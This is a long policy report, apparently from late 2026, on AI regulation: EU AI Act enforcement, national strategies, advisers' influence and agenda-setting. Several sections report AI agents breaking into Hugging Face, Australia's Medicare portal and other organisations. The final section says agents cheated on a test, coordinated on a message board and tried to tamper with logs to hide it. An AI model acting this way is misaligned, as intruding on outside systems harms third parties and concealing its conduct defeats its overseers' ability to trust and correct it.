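The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists risks including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. Trump's voluntary testing programme covers only hacking.

A company can release a model in the EU without permission. It assesses the risks itself, and officials can check its work later. If they find a serious problem, the Commission can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, a power that neither the US nor the UK government has. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

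Most developers show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The law still binds companies that refuse the code, but they have to find another way to show that they comply.

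### Draghi's argument about competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, gave the European Commission his report, *The Future of European Competitiveness*. Draghi argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity mainly because it had missed much of the digital revolution, and that AI could close the gap or widen it. About 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States, and only 11% of European companies were using AI. Draghi estimated that the EU needed to invest an extra €750 billion to €800 billion a year across the whole economy.

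Draghi blamed regulation for part of the problem. The EU had about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators working on digital matters, and overlapping rules were hardest on small companies. But most of the report's remedies concerned money, energy, skills and a more unified European market. Draghi worried about economic decline and did not describe a race to AGI, so the argument gave no reason to think that delaying a frontier model by a few months would be disastrous.

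A year later Draghi called for a pause only in the stage of the AI Act that covered high-risk systems. He had fewer complaints about the rules for general-purpose models, which the code of practice had by then made clearer.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply that August.

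The Commission put growth first in its spending plans. In 2025 it set out to raise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. That October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, presented a plan to spread AI through industry. She said its goal was "to spark innovation and make our businesses more competitive around the world" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*).

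### What the EU changed and what it kept

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). An omnibus is a single law that amends several others. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Part of the AI Act | Before the omnibus | After it |
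|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and electricity networks | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff training in AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies support training, with no guaranteed level |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
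| AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine model developers | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The European Parliament and Council gave both practical and competitive reasons for the delay. They said that technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up the authorities to check compliance. Companies would have had to meet their duties without knowing exactly which tests would satisfy an inspector. The Parliament and Council also wrote of lowering costs and helping smaller companies grow, much as Draghi had.

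An independent online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, concludes that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. That is not quite right, because the EU weakened a duty to train staff that had applied since February 2025.

The omnibus made one small change to the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice and make it valid across the EU. It still publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and companies can rely on a code that passes. The duties to evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and report incidents did not change.

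The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, gained some powers. It became the sole supervisor of most systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. To check these systems, its inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. The office can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate.

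### Did competition weaken the rules for frontier models?

Competitive pressure mainly weakened other parts of the Act. Job applicants rejected by a biased program will wait 16 months longer for the new protections. The delay also affects some safety rules in the narrow sense, because the high-risk list includes software that helps run electricity or water networks and could cause a serious accident. But developers of frontier AI have almost exactly the same duties as they would have had without the omnibus.

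The most likely explanation is that the two sets of rules burden different companies. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of European companies, including manufacturers and banks, which can complain to their own governments. The systemic-risk rules apply to a handful of developers, most of them American. France fought the systemic-risk rules hard in 2023, when it expected them to bind Mistral. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that the EU would accept them if it had several leading laboratories of its own.

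Alarm about AI and cyberattacks may also have helped. Anthropic's Mythos model caused it in the spring of 2026, while the omnibus was going through Parliament, and at least one member asked the Commission whether it had the staff to enforce the rules. Few politicians would have wanted to propose weaker rules for frontier models then.

### How strong is the enforcement?

The Commission's powers over model developers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. A regulation that took effect eight days later sets out how the Commission can get access to a model, appoint outside experts to evaluate it and open proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

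The Commission acted fairly quickly. In late August, Virkkunen told the news site Euractiv in an interview that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time to demand information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The AI Office's limited staff is a bigger worry. Soares reports that the office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical experts than those two teams combined, although it has no rules to enforce. The Commission asked for 38 more people, but hiring them depends on the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, which seems sensible given how few people it has.

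American pressure could also weaken the rules without any change to the text. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate law on digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A commissioner who wants to fine OpenAI has to consider what Washington might do to European exporters. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of how slowly the Commission enforces the Act and how little it spends on enforcement. It also reports Virkkunen's reply to American objections, that good regulation builds the trust innovation depends on.

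### The investigations and the research exemption

The Act's first serious test concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the Commission's questions to leading developers included whether their models can break out of the environments they run in.

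Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers.

Both companies have a possible defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption has a good purpose. If a company could be fined whenever a test went badly, it might run fewer dangerous tests or keep them secret.

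The Commission has several possible answers. The Act requires companies to assess risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it. Stanciuc reports a version of this argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also applies only before a model is on the market. The Next Web identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. A company testing a model it already sells in Europe can hardly claim that the test came before the sale.

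The exemption leaves out testing "in real world conditions", but this is a less convincing answer because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. Although the agents reached the real world, nobody had planned for a model to hack Hugging Face.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that companies also cannot avoid the Act merely by working outside Europe or calling their work research, because its exceptions do not cover every research practice.

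The Commission's case is fairly strong for a model already on sale, but much weaker for one never released. A laboratory could in principle build a very capable model, use it only to develop its successors, and have no obligations under EU rules until it sold one of them. China's rules and British law have the same gap. Virkkunen nevertheless considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

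The duty to report incidents has similar limits. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. Even if the Commission never fines anyone, a decision that the exemption covers these cases would show Parliament and the member states what they need to change.

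### Four smaller AI powers

Australia, India, South Korea and Canada each have an AI safety institute and a minister who promotes AI. The table summarizes each government's position in its main documents and budgets up to early 2026. The sums show what each government chose to fund, but they cover different periods and purposes, so they cannot be used to rank the governments by spending.

| | Australia | India | South Korea | Canada |
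|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Capture the opportunities, spread the benefits, keep people safe | Development and wide access | Join the world's top three AI powers | Adoption and sovereignty |
| Money | A$460 million, already committed | ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion) over five years | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) proposed for 2026 | C$926 million over five years for public computing |
| Safety body | AI Safety Institute, A$29.9 million | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of research centres | AI Safety Institute, inside a state research body | Canadian AI Safety Institute, C$50 million over five years |
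| Binding rules | Existing law | Existing law, plus labels on AI-made media | AI Basic Act, from January 2026 | Existing law; an AI bill lapsed in 2025 |
| Minister | Tim Ayres, industry | Ashwini Vaishnaw, electronics and IT | Bae Kyung-hoon, science | Evan Solomon, AI |

**Australia** considered binding AI rules but did not adopt them. In September 2024 its government made its main proposal for controlling AI risks, ten compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI and powerful general-purpose models. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing this work in August 2025 and estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. In the National AI Plan of December 2025, ministers dropped the guardrails as a single set of rules and chose to rely on existing laws. A week earlier, they had announced the safety institute to study AI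 risks.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the magazine Information Age, reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning tougher rules.

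The breach exposed a weakness in relying on existing law. Under Australia's privacy law, an organisation that holds personal data must tell the regulator about a serious breach. That works when the organisation notices the break-in. Here the company behind the agent was better placed to know what had happened, but the privacy law is not designed to make an intruder report itself. The abandoned guardrails might not have helped much either, since they dealt mainly with how organisations test, document and supervise the AI they supply or use. A narrow duty on developers to report any break-in by their systems would address the problem more directly and cost Australian companies almost nothing.

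**India** has been the most open about putting development first. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" among seven principles and advise against a separate AI law for now. But they also name loss of control as a risk and propose a national database of AI incidents.

The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, has the same order of priorities. It sets aside about ₹4,563 crore for computing power, or 44% of its budget, and ₹20 crore for "safe and trusted AI", or 0.2%. The government offers researchers and start-ups advanced chips for less than a dollar an hour. This spending is reasonable, since few Indian universities can afford such chips and the country has no frontier laboratory to inspect. But the safety money also has to pay for tests in Indian languages. India has used binding rules for a danger its voters already know, ordering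 platforms in February 2026 to label AI-made media and remove unlawful content within hours.

**South Korea** has the most at stake in competition, because its own companies build large models and make the memory chips needed for AI. President Lee Jae-myung wants the country to rank behind only the United States and China, and his government proposed to triple AI spending in 2026. South Korea is also the only one of the four with a general AI law, the AI Basic Act. The act covers both promotion and safety, and its full title mentions both developing AI and building trust.

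Under the Act, developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for responding to incidents. The threshold is ten times the EU's, and officials added further conditions, so the duty was likely to apply to very few models at first. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial sum for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The law still lets the science ministry ask questions, and it requires large foreign companies to name a local representative to answer them.

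South Korea's law seems to present safety as a way to compete. The government wants foreign customers to trust Korean AI but does not want to slow the companies that make it. The law therefore does little to restrain a frontier developer now, and is most useful as a foundation that parliament could strengthen later.

**Canada** once expected to regulate first. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. That June, Evan Solomon, the first minister for AI, said the government would put less weight on warnings and regulation and concentrate on industry growth, adoption, trust and sovereignty.

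Sovereignty here means having computers and data that a foreign government cannot easily reach. American law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and relations with Washington had become much worse. In the budget of November 2025, Canada's government offered C$926 million for public AI computing, although it had already set aside C$800 million of that in 2024. Its safety institute, also created in 2024, received about 2% of that year's C$2.4 billion AI package. Canadian-owned computers protect Canadian data and guard against a foreign supplier cutting off service, but they do not make a dangerous model any safer.

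### How dependence on foreign models changes the choice

Strict rules in the United States or China may slow those countries' own leading AI companies. A country that imports its frontier models mostly avoids this problem, but its ministers worry that strict rules could cut off access to those models, as Britain's do.

That worry is more serious for small markets. Suppose a developer earns €2 billion a year in the EU and €100 million in a smaller country, and that each requires its own tests, which would cost the developer €150 million a year. It would pay for the tests in the EU and leave the smaller country. But if the smaller country accepted the EU's test results and asked only for a copy, the extra cost might be €1 million, and the developer would stay. A small country is therefore much less likely to lose developers if its safety rules match those of a large market than if it writes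 its own. A company might still resist a rule that costs it little, for fear that other countries would copy the rule.

Smaller countries already get some protection from European rules, but little of the information reported under them. If OpenAI improves its security to comply with the EU AI Act, Australians are safer too. However, incident reports go to the EU's AI Office, and nothing in the Act entitles the Australian government to see them.

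Avoiding AI regulation also does not guarantee a country access to American models. The temporary American export control on Anthropic's model in June 2026 made no exception for countries that had held back from regulating. Trade pressure can also extend well beyond AI. In 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Fear of American retaliation is a sensible reason for a small country to choose its rules carefully, and it is a stronger argument against special taxes or local licensing than against a duty to report incidents.

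Many governments respond to dependence on foreign AI by trying to build their own models. South Korea has gone furthest by funding a contest to produce one, but independence has proved difficult. In January 2026 officials dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from the contest, partly because its entry used trained components from Alibaba's Qwen. The remaining teams still need American chips, and Nvidia has promised to supply South Korea with more than 260,000.

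If such a project succeeds, it will also change the politics of safety, because the government will have a national champion to protect, as France did in 2023. Australia currently has no large AI laboratory of its own to object if it requires foreign developers to report incidents, so that rule would be easier to pass now than after it has one.

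## How much do ministers and advisers matter?

Ministers and advisers have clearly affected the details and timing of AI policy, but it is much harder to show that they changed a government's priorities. This is partly because leaders tend to choose advisers who already agree with them, and partly because new advisers often arrive with a new governing party or just after a sudden advance in AI.

### How one person can shape a priority

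Some advisers are influential because they define the problem. In 2020 Ben Buchanan, an academic who later became Biden's special adviser on AI, described AI as a "triad" of algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical goods that very few companies can make, so an official who thinks of AI this way will soon consider controlling chips.

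Advisers can also decide whom the government consults. According to Fortune, Trump said that his Super Intelligence Force would hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. But Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, planned to start with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Those industries know a good deal about cyberattacks but much less about whether a laboratory can control its own models.

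Whoever drafts a document sets the position that others have to argue against. Riley (2026) reports in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* that the task force's charter requires members to plan for threats from AI "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. The charter's wording may show his influence, though the phrase is common in Washington.

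Appointments and dismissals determine who takes part in the argument. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, played a major role in the administration's discussions of AI risk earlier in 2026, according to *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down* (Cameron and Volz, 2026). He left in November. In *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, Matishak (2026) relays reports that Stephen Miller, the new White House chief of staff, had pushed for Cairncross's departure because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job.

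Access to the leader can matter more than an official title. In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order on frontier models, reportedly after hearing concerns from Sacks, who had already left his White House post.

### Biden's advisers and the research centres

Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, traces the October 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and the White House science office. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford and served on Eric Schmidt's AI commission. He became CSET's founding director in 2019 and joined the White House in 2021. Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra also moved from CSET to White House technology posts.

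They brought with them the fairly specific idea that the United States could slow Chinese AI by restricting chips and the machines that make them. Fear that China might reach AGI first was part of the reason for the controls, but Transformer reports that concern about AGI grew among senior officials after ChatGPT was released, a month after the controls. That concern therefore probably explains the later tightening better than it explains the original rule.

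The wish to hold back Chinese technology was older than this network. In his first term, Trump restricted sales of chips to Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to stop exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Matheny had also left the White House to run RAND in July 2022, three months before the controls came out. Another Democratic administration would probably have imposed some restrictions. The CSET group most likely contributed the choice of target and the technical detail, which few other officials could have supplied.

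### Trump's advisers and the investors

Sacks, a venture capitalist, came to the White House through politics. He had raised money for Trump among technology donors, including at an event at his San Francisco home, and was close to JD Vance, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). Sriram Krishnan had been a general partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. The day after Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

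This group's view of AGI helps to explain why it favoured diffusion. Transformer reports that Krishnan dismissed the idea of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events had in effect disproved. Biden's advisers, who also disagreed with this group about regulation, thought AGI might be close, and so cared more about keeping chips from China than about market share.

Their backgrounds did not determine everything they did. Krishnan was a former investor who thought AGI was a distraction. Yet in May 2026 he helped to broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI gave the government early access to their frontier models for testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

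### Who holds the posts now

By early December 2026 only Kratsios still had his original job.

| Post | In late 2025 | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI czar | David Sacks | Jay Clayton |
| Senior adviser on AI policy | Sriram Krishnan | Krishnan left at the end of June |
| Director of the science office | Michael Kratsios | Michael Kratsios |
| Chief of staff | Susie Wiles | Stephen Miller |
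| National cyber director | Sean Cairncross | Jay Clayton, acting |

Sacks stepped down on 26 March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, Reuters reported. Kratsios is the other co-chair. Wiles then coordinated AI policy across the departments for about eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. Miller replaced her on 9 November.

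Clayton became AI czar in October while remaining director of national intelligence. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that he is also acting as cyber director until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official. A former cybersecurity official told Sabin that the reshuffle could concentrate more authority in the White House. The three jobs do overlap, as the administration says in response, but one person now assesses the threat, leads the group that will recommend a response and coordinates cyber defence, so fewer officials are in a position to question the assessment.

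### One British circle, two kinds of advice

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt large AI models safely. That June it appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. He was a technology investor who had recently published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce concentrated on testing models for serious dangers, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

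Matt Clifford, co-founder of a company that invests in start-ups, belonged to the same circle. He was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board and represented Sunak in preparing the Bletchley summit. In July 2024 the new Labour government asked him how AI could help the economy, which led to the growth plan of January 2025.

Clifford's part in both projects suggests that what ministers asked for mattered more than who advised them. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, Sunak wanted to know how to manage a frightening technology, whereas Keir Starmer wanted growth. Clifford's advice was also more consistent than it looks, because someone who expects AI to be extremely powerful has a reason to want both safety tests and data centres. His plan recommended continued support for the institute.

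Hogarth probably influenced what kind of body the institute became. He recruited researchers from leading AI companies into a civil service that normally pays far less, and without them the institute could not have tested frontier models so soon. A conventional appointee might have produced a policy unit that wrote reports. But Sunak had met the heads of the leading laboratories and announced the safety summit before he appointed Hogarth, so he had already turned towards safety when he chose an adviser who agreed.

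### Where the AI brief sits

The department in charge of AI affects which facts reach a minister first. A business ministry hears constantly from companies and answers for their growth, so its officials tend to notice what a safety rule would cost companies. In December 2026 Britain's business secretary argued that an AI law might make the country lose access to frontier models. In the United States the Commerce Department tests models and also has orders to defend American companies against foreign rules. But business ministries often have useful powers. Commerce issues export licences, and Curi reports that the department's voluntary reviews have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

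Science offices are closer to researchers and find it easier to discuss uncertain, long-term dangers, but they rarely have much power over companies. The White House science office mainly advises and coordinates. Britain's science and technology department has a large research budget and runs the AI Security Institute, but it also has to promote the industry that the institute tests.

An intelligence chief sees secret evidence about attacks and can get the attention of a president who would ignore a report from a science adviser. But intelligence agencies look for adversaries, so they may overlook the risk of a model escaping its developer's control by accident. In September 2026, for example, China's minister of state security left loss of control off a list of AI risks, although the national standards committee covered it in detail a day later. Agencies used to secrecy may also publish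 little that outsiders can check.

DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton's appointment put a spy chief in charge of discussions on domestic technology and economic policy. According to Riley, Clayton has called AI a national security issue, rejected a coordinated slowdown and said that "the risk of not being first is high". One would expect a spy chief to frame AI as a race, but the president already held that view before Clayton arrived.

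Clayton's career may matter as much as his office. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires companies to disclose risks to investors. His task force will report on how the government handles disclosures of security breaches, and Kupor told Axios that outside audits and reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law. This sounds more like financial regulation than espionage. But almost anyone in Clayton's place would have asked about disclosure after the summer's incidents with AI agents.

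An organisation chart can also be misleading about who staff report to. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre is still part of the Commerce Department, but its staff may now find it harder to publish results that the White House dislikes.

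### Money on both sides

Sacks had the most direct conflict of interest. He was a "special government employee", which let him keep his private work while serving the government for up to 130 days (Institute for Family Studies, *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026). He held the post for more than a year because he did not serve those days consecutively (Mitchell, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026). Transformer lists Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI among his investments. He sold some holdings and received ethics waivers, but in November 2025 the *New York Times* still counted at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied using the job to benefit himself.

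The council Sacks now co-chairs includes the investor Marc Andreessen, Sergey Brin of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence, calls it a "who's who" of his peers. The council can only make recommendations, and a government needs to hear from people who build AI. But these members have similar interests and can reach the president more easily than most of the people their advice would affect.

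Biden's network depended on a different source of money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Transformer, which has the same main funder, reports that the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million and that the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Chhabra also joined Anthropic after leaving government. The company supports the chip controls he had worked on, though that does not show that he expected the job at the time.

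Holdings like Sacks's are the more serious conflict in one respect, because an investor may gain directly from a decision to allow chip sales, while a researcher on a foundation's grant does not become richer when the government restricts them. But a foundation can influence who becomes an expert in the first place. If it pays for most of the jobs in a small field, a White House that needs specialists will mostly find people who share the foundation's priorities, even though they have no shares to declare.

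Investments and philanthropic influence also need different remedies. An adviser with investments can sell them or stay out of certain decisions. The British government made Hogarth give up personal holdings in companies that build large AI models. Philanthropic influence calls for think tanks and fellowships to publish who pays them, and for governments to consult specialists with other sources of income. Neither kind of financial tie shows that the advice was wrong, and an official can sincerely hold a view for years before someone pays to promote it.

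### Did policy change when the people did?

If advisers determine policy, it should change soon after they are replaced and stay fairly stable while they remain. The American record only partly fits this.

Trump would almost certainly have revoked Biden's AI order even if he had chosen a different AI czar. The Republican Party had promised the revocation in its July 2024 platform, five months before Trump named Sacks to the role.

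Chip sales in 2025 are a better test because the adviser stayed the same. Sacks was in office both when the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and when it agreed, by August, to allow them again. His arguments may have helped bring about the reversal, but his presence cannot explain both decisions. Nvidia's lobbying and the trade negotiations with China are at least as plausible as explanations for the reversal.

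The turn towards testing in 2026 followed a change of personnel much more closely. Sacks left in March and Wiles took over. She and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, Curi reports, while Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon were wary of it. By June the president had issued an order on testing. But Anthropic's Mythos model also caused alarm about hacking that spring, and Krishnan, Sacks's ally, was arranging access to models before he left. The danger would probably have led to some kind of testing under Sacks too, perhaps later and with less pressure on the companies.

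The cancelled signing in May is the strongest evidence of one person's influence. It was cancelled within hours of Sacks's reported objection, which left little time for other causes, and the review period then fell from 90 days to 30. But the agreement that Krishnan had helped to broker that month already used a 30-day window, according to Constantin, so the drafters may have copied that number. Trump still signed an order 12 days after the cancellation, so Sacks seems to have delayed and perhaps softened it without persuading Trump to drop the idea.

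Miller's arrival will be even harder to assess. *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (Whisnant, 2026) reports that he replaced Wiles days after Republicans lost control of Congress. A series of technology outages began that week. If the administration becomes stricter or more relaxed about AI this winter, observers could attribute the change to Miller, the election or the outages. If the voluntary reviews continue, that would suggest they never depended much on Wiles.

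### Records that would settle it

Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence of personal influence. A convincing case would include a draft that changed soon after a particular meeting, in the direction the adviser wanted and against the leader's earlier plans. Calendars and call logs could confirm that the meeting took place. Memos setting out the options would show whether anyone had offered the leader a real alternative. For Britain, the important documents would be the instructions ministers gave Clifford in 2024 and any earlier draft in which they asked about safety.

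Most of these papers will stay closed for years. The public can start requesting a US president's records five years after the administration ends, which means January 2030 for Biden, and a president can restrict some of them for up to twelve years. Britain normally opens government files after twenty years.

An advisory group's legal status also affects what the public can see. Federal advisory committees with outside members generally have to hold open meetings and keep minutes, but groups made up entirely of full-time officials do not. Ruberry lists Sacks as a member of the Super Intelligence Force, and if that is correct, there may be a legal argument for opening the group's meetings. Riley instead describes him as an adviser from outside government, in which case he could influence the group's report without leaving much of a public record.

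## How does safety concern reach the policy agenda?

Officials know of far more dangers than they have time to deal with, so an adviser who worries about AI can do little until they make time for the issue. Leaders in Washington and Canberra began working seriously on AI safety in September 2026, although the break-ins that alarmed them had happened in June and July.

### Problems, proposals and politics

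The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how an issue gets this kind of attention in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed people in and around the American federal government in the late 1970s, mostly about health and transport, and concluded that three things have to come together:

- **A recognised problem.** People put up with many bad conditions. A condition becomes a problem when officials decide that they ought to do something about it.
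- **A ready proposal.** Specialists work on their favourite ideas for years, often before anyone has asked for them. The ideas that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians.
- **A favourable political moment.** Elections, new leaders and the public mood affect what a government is willing to take on.

Kingdon called the period when all three are present a "policy window", and it is usually short. A policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and reputation in getting a particular proposal adopted, uses the window to present that proposal as a solution to the problem, even if it was developed long before the problem arose.

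A focusing event can open a policy window. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, described it as a sudden, fairly rare event, such as an oil spill, that causes or could cause harm and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Securitisation can also open a window, although Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set out the theory in 1998, argued that it works only if the audience accepts that the threat is real.

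Kingdon's account is more useful for explaining new laws than for predicting them, because anyone looking back at a law can usually find a problem, a proposal and a good moment. But it suggests that governments in a crisis will mostly adopt measures that specialists have already worked out, even if the people raising the alarm asked for something else.

### The open letters of 2023

The response to the 2023 open letters fits this expectation. That March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

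The letters helped to establish that there was a problem, but a pause was not ready to implement. No agency had clear power to order one or a way to check that laboratories had obeyed. Testing was much closer to ready, since the laboratories already did some of it and governments could hire people who knew how. The politics also favored testing, because Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety and Joe Biden could act without Congress. By November both governments had announced institutes to test models, and neither had ordered a pause. The letters were not the only cause, as ChatGPT had already made AI a subject of public conversation.

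Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives another reason why a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about those dangers. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The point about research is fair, but a pause would also have given legislators time to write rules, which did not require a dangerous model.

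### What happened in 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent opened both public and non-public files, though he did not believe it had reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, later gave the Senate the details. Of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days hiding this, partly by trying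 to interfere with logs. Painter called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

Anthropic and OpenAI made similar disclosures about a week apart, and both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards, according to Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

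By then, some people inside the companies were arguing for a wider slowdown. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), a blog post of 6 September, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until laboratories had shared safety standards.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

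Three senators reacted that week. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) describes all three actions.

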